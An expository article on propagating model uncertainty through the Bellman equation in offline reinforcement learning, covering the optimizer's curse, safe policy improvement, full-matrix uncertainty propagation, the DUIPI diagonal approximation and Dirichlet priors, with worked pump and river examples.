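# Propagating model uncertainty through the Bellman equation for cautious offline policies

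## Learning a policy from fixed data, and what stays uncertain

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A controller repeatedly acts on a system, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and the aim is to find a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The controller usually learns by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, uses a fixed set of recorded transitions with no further interaction, for practical reasons. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives gas turbine control as a case where experiments on the running plant could be unsafe, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) mentions robotics and healthcare.

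A model learned from a finite record is only approximate, and its errors become errors in the estimated value of each action. Uncertainty propagation is a standard statistical tool for tracing errors from the inputs of a calculation to its result. Schneegass, Hans and Udluft applied it to the Bellman equation at Siemens, in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms compute a standard deviation for every estimated value, and the policy prefers actions whose value minus a multiple of that standard deviation is high. The best-known version is DUIPI, the "diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration".

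### States, actions and the Bellman update

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states *s*, which are the situations the system can be in, and a set of actions *a*. The transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. Each transition gives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

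For each state, a policy π gives either the action to take or a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each available action. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state *s* onwards under π. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum when the controller takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π.

For the best policy, the Q-values solve an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and one can find them by turning the equation into an update and repeating it:

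$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')\Big]$$

The procedure, called value iteration, starts with every value at zero. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge. Replacing the maximum with the average $\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$ evaluates a given policy instead of finding the best one.

Take a pump that is either running or broken. An operator can run it gently, which earns 1 per step and never breaks it, or hard, which earns 2 per step but breaks it half the time. A broken pump earns nothing from then on. Let γ be 0.9, and let $V_k$ be the larger of the two Q-values of the running pump after pass *k*. The updates are

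$$Q_{k+1}(\text{gentle})=1+0.9\,V_k,\qquad Q_{k+1}(\text{hard})=2+0.9\cdot 0.5\,V_k$$

| Pass | Gentle | Hard | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | hard |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.90 | hard |
| 3 | 3.61 | 3.31 | gentle |
| 4 | 4.25 | 3.62 | gentle |
| limit | 10.00 | 6.50 | gentle |

Running the pump hard has the higher value for the first two passes because a breakdown loses little income over so short a horizon. Later passes include more of the lost future income, so running gently then has the higher value. The 6.5 in the last row is the value of running hard once and gently from then on. Always running hard would yield only 2/(1 − 0.45), or about 3.6.

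### The estimated model and its flattering errors

In the offline setting nobody has the true probabilities. The obvious substitute is to count. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the record contains action *a* in state *s*, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those occasions that ended in *s'*, then

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

and the estimated reward is the average of the recorded rewards. The MDP with these numbers in it is the estimated model. Where the record has no instance of an action in some state the fraction has no meaning, and one needs a convention. Engelen and colleagues disable the action in that state. In the grid-world experiments of Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, an unseen action gets a random reward and leads to every state with equal probability, which leaves it available and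 possibly attractive.

Value iteration runs on the estimated model exactly as it would on the true one, but it treats a frequency of three out of three the same as three thousand out of three thousand. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the model does not account for the uncertainty of its point estimates.

Suppose the record, gathered on several identical pumps, contains 200 gentle steps and three hard ones. There is a 1/8 chance that no pump breaks down during the three hard steps. In that case, the estimated chance of a breakdown from running hard is zero, and the estimated value of running hard forever is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy in the estimated model therefore runs the pump hard. On the real pump, this policy earns 3.6, while gentle running would have earned 10.

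Unlucky records do not offset this overestimate. If the pump breaks in even one of the three trials, the estimated survival rate is at most 2/3, below the 8/9 at which hard running would overtake gentle running. The policy then stays gentle, however far the estimate for hard running falls below the truth. Averaged over all possible records, the chosen policy has an estimated value of 11.25 and a real value of 9.2, even though the survival frequency is right on average.

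Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this as a general property of decisions. Someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours estimates that err upwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the effect maximization bias. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, give a simpler example with two actions whose random rewards have the same distribution, with mean zero. The larger of the two sample averages has a positive expectation, which is about 0.11 when the rewards have unit variance and each action is sampled 25 times.

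More data on the pump would quickly reduce the risk. After thirty hard trials instead of three, the chance of a record lucky enough to mislead the policy is about four in a million. More actions would raise the risk. With ten different rarely tried actions, each as bad as hard running and each tried three times, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 74%. Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions whose reward is either 0 or 1. One has a mean of 0.99 and 10,000 recorded trials, while the others have means of 0.01 and one trial each. At least one bad action almost certainly earned a 1 on its single trial, so choosing by the highest average means choosing a bad action, even though the estimate for the good one is practically perfect. They concede that the example may look contrived, but answer that picking an action there corresponds to picking a whole policy in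 an ordinary MDP, where the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies.

They also prove an inequality that puts the asymmetry in general form. Let *f* be the true worth of a choice and $\hat f$ its estimate, let $x^*$ be the truly best choice and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)$$

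The first term on the right is small if the estimate does not badly understate the value of at least one good choice. The last term is small only if the estimate does not greatly overstate the value of any choice. In the first term, $f(x)$ cancels, leaving $f(x^*)-\hat f(x)$. For the unlucky pump record, this difference is lowest at hard running, where it equals 10 − 20 = −10. The last term is 20 − 3.6, or about 16.4. The two terms add up to 6.4, which is exactly what the policy loses by running the real pump hard instead of gently. Since the estimate for gentle running is correct, the whole loss comes from overestimating the value of hard running.

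In problems with several steps, the error also spreads to other estimates. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how this happens when the Bellman update uses the estimate for a poorly covered action to compute other estimates. In the pump example, the inflated 20 raises the Q-value of gentle running to 1 + 0.9 · 20 = 19, even though the record on gentle running has no errors.

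To remove the bias, Mannor and colleagues propose choosing the policy on one half of the data and estimating its value on the other. This gives a trustworthy estimate of the policy's value but does not improve the policy, and they say they have no solution to that problem.

### Two kinds of "not knowing what will happen"

The later calculations must distinguish model uncertainty from the environment's own randomness, though both are called uncertainty. Model uncertainty is ignorance of the true transition probabilities and rewards, and it shrinks with more data. The environment's randomness would remain even if every probability were known exactly.

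Randomness in an action's payment and uncertainty about its expected payment can each be large while the other is zero. If an action pays 0 or 10 on the toss of a coin known to be fair, the payments have a standard deviation of 5, but the expected payment is known to be exactly 5 and further trials would add nothing to that knowledge. If an untried action always pays the same amount, either 0 or 10, there is no randomness, but the amount is unknown until the first trial. Schneegass and colleagues make the same point about a system known to be deterministic, where a single observation of a state and action leaves no uncertainty about that pair.

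The two are related, since a noisier system takes longer to learn. If an event has true probability *p*, its observed frequency over *n* independent trials has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the pump's survival under hard running, that is 0.29 after three trials and 0.029 after three hundred.

*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) calls the two quantities parametric variance and internal variance, and illustrates each with a thought experiment. Internal variance is how much the return varies when we fix the model and run the same policy many times from the same state. Parametric variance is how much the policy's estimated value varies when we collect many data sets and build a model from each.

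In their 2007 paper, Mannor and colleagues ran the parametric experiment on the mailing and purchase records of 1.72 million customers of a catalogue firm. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent, split the records into 250 parts of roughly 657,000 observations each, and estimated the value of the firm's existing mailing policy from each part. The full data gave an average value of 28.54 dollars per customer. The 250 estimates averaged 28.65 dollars, with a standard deviation of 0.97, and 95% of them lay between about 26.6 and 30.5 dollars. This spread arose for a fixed policy, before any maximising, and with far more data than most industrial applications can offer. The systematic error was negligible next to the spread, which is one reason to focus on computing the variance. In a related test with larger parts, the spread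 rose from 3.3% of the value at a discount factor of 0.98 to 5.3% at 0.996, where future rewards carry more weight.

The importance of internal variance and model uncertainty depends on who bears the result. The catalogue firm adds up profits over many customers, so the luck of individual customers averages out, but a mistaken model affects all of them at once. For the owner of a single financial portfolio, the internal variance also matters. Uncertainty propagation as Schneegass and colleagues define it covers only model uncertainty, so a policy it rates as safe may still carry a large risk in any single run, provided the odds are well known.

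### Safe policy improvement

Offline data normally come from something that already works, such as a conventional controller or the habits of human operators. This is the behaviour policy, or baseline, written $\pi_b$. Its existence suggests a modest aim for the new policy: do not fall below it. Safe policy improvement is the task of finding a policy π for which

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}(s_0)\ge V^{\pi_b}(s_0)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

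where $s_0$ is the initial state, both values refer to the true MDP, ζ is the admissible loss, and δ is the admissible probability of failure. The randomness behind the probability is that of the data set. Galesloot and colleagues point out that ζ is slack, so that a policy can satisfy the formula without improving on anything. Nor does "safe" mean here that the system stays out of dangerous states, unless the behaviour policy already kept it out of them.

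Suppose the pump's operators ran it gently 98.5% of the time. Their policy is worth about 9.5. In one record out of eight, the best policy in the estimated model is worth almost 6 less than theirs. One in eight is more than δ = 0.05, so choosing a policy this way fails the test even at the generous margin ζ = 5.

Proofs that a method passes the test tend to require a great deal of data. Scholl and colleagues reproduce one such guarantee for SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping"), an algorithm that departs from the behaviour policy only for actions recorded more than a threshold number of times. With 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a margin of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 million observations of a single action in a single state. Engelen and colleagues report that, in practice, people often set the threshold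 by hand and then work out what margin it supports.

### Lowering values or restricting the policy

Scholl and colleagues sort the existing algorithms by how they use the uncertainty of an action in a state. Some, including uncertainty propagation methods such as DUIPI, lower the action's estimated value, so that an uncertain action has to look much better than a familiar one before the policy takes it. Others, such as SPIBB, leave the values unchanged and restrict the set of policies, allowing less departure from the behaviour policy where data are scarce.

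The value-lowering methods differ mainly in how much computation the penalty takes. RaMDP, the "reward-adjusted MDP", subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from the estimated reward, where the user chooses the constant κ. R-MIN gives every action with too few observations the worst value any MDP with those rewards could produce. DUIPI estimates the variance of each Q-value and updates it in parallel with the Q-values, so the penalty also reflects uncertainty about the states that the action leads to later.

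Methods built on neural networks divide similarly. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, they either keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or make the learned values conservative. Buckman and colleagues argue that lowering values is the better principle. They show that a penalty on distance from the recorded behaviour amounts to an uncertainty penalty with the crudest possible estimate of uncertainty. This penalty remains however much data is collected, so the policy may never become optimal. They count SPIBB among the methods of this kind, but the objection applies less to SPIBB because it lifts its restriction on an action once the count passes the threshold. They also acknowledged in 2020 that only the crude estimate was available for neural networks. Better estimates are possible with a finite table of states and actions, and the quality of a value-lowering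 method then depends on the standard deviation it computes, which for the pump is that of a value of 20 based on three observations.

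## How variance is carried through the Bellman update

Calculating a standard deviation for the pump's estimated value of 20 requires the standard deviation of the estimated survival rate and a rule for converting it into an error in the value. Physicists routinely apply the same rule to measurement errors.

### The first-order rule

Suppose a calculation turns a list of estimates *x* into a list of results *f*(*x*). The rule is

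$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)=D\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,D^{\mathsf T},\qquad D_{ij}=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The covariance matrix Cov(*x*) has the variances of the estimates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two estimates tend to err in the same direction and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions. The Jacobian matrix *D* contains the slopes, meaning how much each result changes per unit of change in each input. For one result with two inputs, the rule becomes

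$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=D_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)+D_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2)+2D_1D_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$$

Hans (2014) explains in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* that the rule is based on a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces *f* with its tangent at the estimate. The expansion is exact if *f* is linear and approximate otherwise.

Running the pump hard forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9*p*) if it survives each step with probability *p*. The slope of this value is 1.8/(1 − 0.9*p*)², or 5.95 at the true survival rate of 0.5. After 300 trials the survival rate has a standard deviation of 0.029, so the rule gives the value a standard deviation of 0.17. This is close to the actual change in value, which rises by 0.18 if *p* increases by 0.029 and falls by 0.16 if *p* decreases by the same amount. After three trials the standard deviation of *p* is 0.29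 and the rule gives 1.7, but the value actually rises by 3.3 or falls by 1.2, because the slope changes too much over that range for a linear approximation to be accurate.

For a fixed policy, Mannor and colleagues gave a condition in 2004 that indicates how small the errors should be. They write the estimated value as a power series in the error of the transition matrix. The later terms shrink geometrically if the size of that error is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. One measure of its size is the largest sum of absolute errors in any row of the matrix. By this measure, an error of one standard deviation for the pump is 0.06 after 300 trials and 0.58 after three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows that longer horizons require more accurate estimates.

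### The joint covariance of values, probabilities and rewards

Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2008, applied the rule to the Bellman update. Their full-matrix method puts the Q-values, the estimated transition probabilities and the estimated rewards into one long vector and updates the covariance matrix of that vector on every pass of value iteration:

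$$C^{m}=D^{m-1}\,C^{m-1}\,(D^{m-1})^{\mathsf T},\qquad C^0=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&\mathrm{Cov}(P)&\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)\\0&\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)^{\mathsf T}&\mathrm{Cov}(R)\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in $C^0$ belong to the initial Q-values, which are all exactly zero and so have no uncertainty. The Jacobian has the form

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}D_{QQ}&D_{QP}&D_{QR}\\0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}$$

The two lower rows only copy the probabilities and rewards, since a pass does not change them. The blocks of the top row are the slopes of the Bellman update for $Q(s,a)$:

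| Block | Slope with respect to | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{QQ}$ | an earlier Q-value, $Q(s',a')$ | $\gamma\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ |
| $D_{QP}$ | a probability, $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ | $\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$ |
| $D_{QR}$ | a reward, $\hat R(s,a,s')$ | $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ |

The update for $Q(s,a)$ has zero slope with respect to the transition probabilities and rewards of other state-action pairs, because they do not appear in it and affect it only through the earlier Q-values. Within a single pass, the update is a sum of products, so the linear approximation omits only products of two or more errors.

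The probabilities and rewards have to stay in the vector because value iteration uses the same estimates on every pass. If a reward estimate is too high, the first pass adds the error to Q, and each later pass adds it again to values that already contain it. This makes the errors in Q and the reward correlated, so computing the next variance correctly requires their covariance.

A system with one state and one action shows the arithmetic. Let the estimated reward have variance 1, and let γ be 0.9. After one pass Q equals the reward, so its variance is 1 and its covariance with the reward is also 1. The next pass computes the reward plus 0.9 times the old Q, with variance

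$$1+0.9^2\cdot 1+2\cdot 0.9\cdot 1=3.61$$

The last term comes from the covariance. The standard deviation is now 1.9, and over further passes it approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. This is correct because the value is the reward divided by 1 − 0.9, so an error of 1 in the reward causes an error of 10 in the value.

### Why the iteration settles

Schneegass and colleagues prove that the Q-values and the covariance matrix together converge to a unique fixed point, whatever the initial Q-values. The Q-values do not depend on the covariances in this version of the algorithm, so they converge as in ordinary value iteration. Once they have settled, the Jacobian settles too, and each further pass multiplies by the same matrix *D*. After *n* such passes the top row of the accumulated product contains $(D_{QQ})^n$ and the sums

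$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D_{QQ})^i\,D_{QP}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D_{QQ})^i\,D_{QR}$$

Each row of $D_{QQ}$ is a probability distribution over the next state and action, multiplied by γ. Its powers therefore shrink to zero at least as fast as $\gamma^n$, which removes any trace of the initial covariance of Q. The sum of the powers converges to $(I-D_{QQ})^{-1}$, as a geometric series does for ordinary numbers. The covariance matrix of the Q-values is then

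$$C^*_{QQ}=(I-D_{QQ})^{-1}\,B\,\big((I-D_{QQ})^{-1}\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}D_{QP}&D_{QR}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{Cov}(P)&\mathrm{Cov}(P,R)\\ \mathrm{Cov}(P,R)^{\mathsf T}&\mathrm{Cov}(R)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}D_{QP}&D_{QR}\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix *B* is the covariance of the errors that wrong probabilities and rewards cause in a single Bellman update. The entries of $(I-D_{QQ})^{-1}$ are the expected discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. An error in one state-action pair therefore affects the values in proportion to how often the policy returns to that pair, and pairs that the policy never reaches do not affect the values of the others. The square roots of the diagonal of $C^*_{QQ}$ are the standard deviations σQ.

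The theorem is qualified with "almost surely" because the proof allows for exceptional cases in which $I-D_{QQ}$ has no inverse. These cases cannot occur when the discount factor γ is below 1, because each row of $D_{QQ}$ sums to γ. More seriously, if two actions in a state have exactly equal values, the maximum has no single slope, and the computed covariance depends on which action the algorithm picks. The proof also does not cover policies that choose actions by value minus a multiple of σQ, because the covariances then influence the policy, which may oscillate.

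### Variances from relative frequencies

The propagation needs covariances for the estimated probabilities and rewards. Schneegass and colleagues accept any meaningful covariance matrix, including one that links neighbouring states which are likely to behave alike. In practice they treat each state-action pair as a separate experiment. The next states recorded for the pair are then independent draws from one distribution, like rolls of a loaded die, and the counts follow a multinomial distribution. With relative frequencies as estimates, the covariance within one pair is

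$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a),\hat P(s''\mid s,a)\big)=\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(\delta_{s's''}-\hat P(s''\mid s,a)\big)}{N(s,a)-1}$$

where δ is 1 if the two next states are the same and 0 otherwise. The covariance between two different next states is negative, because the probabilities sum to one and an overestimate of one forces an underestimate elsewhere. Between different pairs all covariances are zero. For the rewards, the variance of the mean is the sample variance of the rewards recorded for a transition, divided by the number of those records minus one.

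Steps recorded from a running system depend on each other, because the outcome of one determines which state comes next. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, prove that the simple model, which treats the steps as separate experiments, is still correct in the limit of large data. The errors in each pair's estimated transition probabilities, multiplied by the square root of the pair's count, approach a normal distribution with the multinomial covariance within each pair and zero covariance between pairs. This holds even if the behaviour policy changed over time or depended on the history, provided the influence of the past fades quickly enough and the policy keeps returning to every pair. The time between visits may grow, but must grow more slowly than the number of visits.

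They also show that no estimator of the transition probabilities can satisfy such a theorem if the behaviour policy stops taking an action, so that even an endless record would contain it only finitely many times. Operators who try a setting a few times and then drop it produce this kind of data. The theory therefore gives the least support to the input variances for rare actions, where a cautious policy needs them most.

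With independent pairs, the matrix *B* becomes diagonal. If the reward errors are also independent of the transition errors, the entry for a pair is

$$B(s,a)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]}{N(s,a)-1}+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)^2\,\big(\sigma\hat R(s,a,s')\big)^2$$

The numerator is the spread in value between the action's outcomes. If the outcomes are equally good, the action contributes no transition variance, no matter how poorly the data determine their probabilities.

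Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a covariance of the same form differently. They treat the optimal Q-values as a function defined implicitly by the Bellman equation, differentiate it, and prove that the estimated Q-values are normally distributed around the true ones in the limit of large data. Their theorem requires a unique best action in every state and a behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. If several actions tie for best, the estimated policy keeps switching between them and the limiting distribution may not be normal, in which case the standard deviation no longer gives the usual confidence levels.

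Mannor and colleagues tested a similar variance formula on smaller data sets, having derived it for a fixed policy from a second-order expansion. They generated random ten-state systems, drew 1,000 data sets from each, and counted how often the estimated value lay within one or two estimated standard deviations of the true value. The shares were close to the 68% and 95% that a normal distribution implies. The match was looser on the catalogue firm's data, which they attribute to customers not behaving like a true Markov process. Because the policy was chosen in advance, the test does not cover the optimizer's curse, which a standard deviation does not correct.

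### Zero variance and the choice of prior

Estimating transition probabilities by relative frequency fails in the pump example. Three survivals in three trials give $\hat P = 1$, so the variance formula gives 1 · (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If hard steps always gave a reward of 2, the reward variance is also zero. The value of 20 therefore has a propagated standard deviation of zero, and subtracting any multiple of it makes the policy no more cautious.

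Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, point out the weakness that the variance is zero when there are only two observations and they are identical. With a single observation, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation needs a convention for that case as well.

Their remedy is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the counts with a prior distribution over the possible transition probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like imaginary observations made before the real ones. If each possible next state starts with a parameter α, the parameter after the data is $\alpha_{s'}=\alpha+N(s,a,s')$. With $\alpha_0$ as the sum of these parameters over all next states, the estimate and its variance are

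$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\alpha_{s'}}{\alpha_0},\qquad \big(\sigma\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)^2=\frac{\alpha_{s'}(\alpha_0-\alpha_{s'})}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

Setting α = 0 reproduces the relative frequencies, with *N* + 1 in place of *N* − 1 in the variance. Identical observations still give zero variance, which is correct if the system is known to be deterministic. Schneegass and colleagues used this setting for a deterministic benchmark. Setting α = 1 makes all possible distributions equally likely before any data are observed. With many states, this is a strong belief that an action could lead to almost any state.

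Hans and Udluft consider both settings unreasonable for most applications and propose

$$\alpha=\frac{m}{|S|}$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and *m* is the average number of next states that one expects an action to have. The imaginary observations then add up to *m* for each pair, however many states there are. A few real observations outweigh them, but the variance does not fall to zero. One can also estimate *m* from the data. Hans mentions a related proposal by Friedman and Singer, who place a prior on the set of possible outcomes itself.

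The following figures apply to a system with 100 states in which every recorded use of an action led to the same next state. They show the estimated probability of that next state, plus or minus its standard deviation.

| Estimator | After 2 observations | After 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 2/100 | 0.51 ± 0.22 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |

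A small variance is only as reliable as the prior. In the bottom row, the estimate is poor but its standard deviation is small, because the prior's hundred imaginary observations outweigh the two real ones. The calculation therefore treats the transition as well known when hardly anything is known about it.

For the pump, gentle running has one possible next state and hard running has two, while a broken pump stays broken under either action. The average number of possible next states is therefore *m* = 1.25, and with two states α is 0.625. After three survivals in three trials, the estimated survival rate is 3.625/4.25, or 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The prior supplies this missing variance and also lowers the estimated value of running hard forever from 20 to 8.6. The first-order rule gives that value a standard deviation of 5.2, which is rough because the error in the survival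 rate is too large for a good linear approximation. Gentle running, with 200 observations, has an estimated value of about 9.7, so it is now the better choice even before any penalty.

### The diagonal approximation

DUIPI uses the same inputs but keeps only their variances. If all covariances are zero, the first-order rule reduces to a sum of squares:

$$(\sigma f)^2=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2(\sigma x_i)^2$$

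Hans and Udluft apply this to the Bellman update, with the slopes that also appear in the full-matrix method. Each pass computes the Q-values as usual and then their variances:

$$\begin{aligned}\big(\sigma Q^m(s,a)\big)^2={}&\sum_{s'}\big(\gamma\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)^2\big(\sigma V^{m-1}(s')\big)^2\\&+\sum_{s'}\big(\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{m-1}(s')\big)^2\big(\sigma\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)^2\\&+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)^2\big(\sigma\hat R(s,a,s')\big)^2\end{aligned}$$

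The top line is the variance inherited from the values of the next states. If the policy later enters a poorly explored region, the uncertainty there spreads backwards one step per pass, weakened by the discount factor and the probability of going there. Squaring the probabilities makes errors in different next states average out. If those errors are independent, ten equally likely next states of equal variance contribute a tenth of the variance that one of them would if it were certain to come next.

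The middle line is the variance due to the estimated transition probabilities. An error in a probability matters in proportion to the transition's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The bottom line is the variance due to the estimated rewards, which is zero if the reward function is known.

The variance of a state's value depends on the policy. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, $(\sigma V)^2$ is simply the variance of that Q-value. For a policy that chooses actions at random, the value is a weighted average, and the weights enter the variance squared:

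$$V^m(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^m(s,a),\qquad \big(\sigma V^m(s)\big)^2=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2\,\big(\sigma Q^m(s,a)\big)^2$$

These formulas are a better basis for an implementation than the pseudocode in Schneegass and colleagues' 2010 book chapter, which mistakenly weights the variances by π instead of π². The formula in the same chapter has the square. For a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, using π doubles the variance of the state's value.

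The iteration starts with all values and variances at zero. For a fixed policy, the variances converge because the squared weights in the inherited term sum to at most γ². Once the Q-values have converged, each pass multiplies any remaining error in the variances by at most γ².

### One update by hand

Suppose the record contains 20 uses of an action in some state. Fifteen led to a state currently worth 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and five led to a state worth 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The discount factor is 0.9 and the transitions themselves pay nothing, which is known for certain. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so

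$$Q=0.9\,(0.75\cdot 10+0.25\cdot 0)=6.75$$

The variance inherited from the next states is

$$(0.9\cdot 0.75)^2\cdot 1^2+(0.9\cdot 0.25)^2\cdot 2^2=0.456+0.203=0.658$$

With relative frequencies, both probabilities have the variance 0.75 · 0.25/19 = 0.00987. The variance due to the transition estimates is therefore

$$(0.9\cdot 10)^2\cdot 0.00987+(0.9\cdot 0)^2\cdot 0.00987=0.799$$

The reward variance is zero. The total variance is 1.457, so the Q-value of 6.75 has a standard deviation of about 1.21. The full-matrix method would give the same transition variance in this step, because the covariance between the two probabilities has no effect when one of the states has a value of zero.

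Further observations of this action would reduce only part of the uncertainty. With 80 uses in the same proportions, the variance due to the transition estimates falls to 0.19, but the inherited variance stays at 0.658, so the standard deviation is still 0.92. Even unlimited data on this state-action pair would leave a standard deviation of 0.81. Reducing it further requires data on what happens after the next state.

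### Computing time and memory

One pass of ordinary value iteration takes time proportional to |*S*|²|*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions. DUIPI computes three more sums of the same length for each state-action pair, so its time and memory grow at the same rate as value iteration's. For the full-matrix method, Schneegass and colleagues give an upper bound on the time per pass proportional to (|*S*||*A*|)^2.376. The exponent comes from the fastest matrix multiplication algorithm known at the time.

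Hans and Udluft measured both methods on Wet-Chicken, a benchmark in which a canoeist paddles on a grid-shaped river. The canoeist earns more closer to a waterfall but has to start again after going over it. The times are for computing one policy on a single core of a desktop processor of that period.

| River | States | Full-matrix method | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s |
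| 10 × 10 | 100 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | not feasible | 1.61 s |

On the middle river, DUIPI is more than 30,000 times faster than the full-matrix method. Going from 25 to 100 states multiplies DUIPI's time by 17, close to the theoretical 16. The full-matrix method's time rises by a factor of nearly 200, although an exponent of 2.376 would imply about 27. This looks more like growth with the fourth power of the number of states, which is how the joint covariance matrix grows if the program stores all of it. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 Q-values, 50,000 probabilities and 50,000 rewards, so the matrix has about ten billion entries.

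Most of those entries are zero when each action leads to only a few states. Schneegass and colleagues used this to run the full-matrix method on a gas turbine model with 1,296 states, so the 400-state limit in the Wet-Chicken test is not fundamental. Both methods are practical on very small problems. In their test on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with two actions, recomputing the policy after each of 5,000 steps took seven minutes with the full matrix and 14 seconds with DUIPI.

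The closed form also reduces computation. For a fixed policy and independent state-action pairs, *B* is diagonal, and the covariance of the Q-values follows from one matrix inverse with |*S*||*A*| rows. For the 10 × 10 river, that is 500 rows instead of roughly 100,000. The inverse must be recomputed whenever the policy changes, but the closed form avoids carrying the covariances of all probabilities and rewards through every pass.

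Simulation can also avoid the linear approximation. Hans draws many complete models from the Dirichlet distributions, evaluates the policy in each, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting values. The policy must be the same in every model, because if each had its own optimal policy, the standard deviation would mix uncertainty about a policy's value with differences between policies.

Hans demonstrates the method on a system with three states and 13 recorded transitions. Staying in the first state earns a certain 0.1 per step. The recorded transitions make it look profitable to leave for the other two states, but the action that looks attractive there has a true average reward of −0.05. In the estimated model, leaving is worth 2.65 and staying once before leaving is worth 2.53. Over 1,000 sampled models, these values average 1.23 and 1.21 under the same policy, with standard deviations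 of 5.71 and 5.28. The apparent advantage of leaving is tiny compared with its uncertainty. The averages are less than half the values in the estimated model because values are not linear in the transition probabilities. The first-order rule does not correct for this shift in the mean.

Hans says the drawback of sampling is computing time. But if evaluating each sampled model took as long as a whole DUIPI run, evaluating 1,000 models of the 10 × 10 river would take about 34 seconds, not counting the time to draw them. That is a thousand times slower than DUIPI but about thirty times faster than the published full-matrix run.

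## Choosing actions by the lower value

Once every Q-value has a standard deviation, a policy can weigh how good an action looks against how well the data support that estimate. The lower value of an action is

$$Q_\xi(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q(s,a)$$

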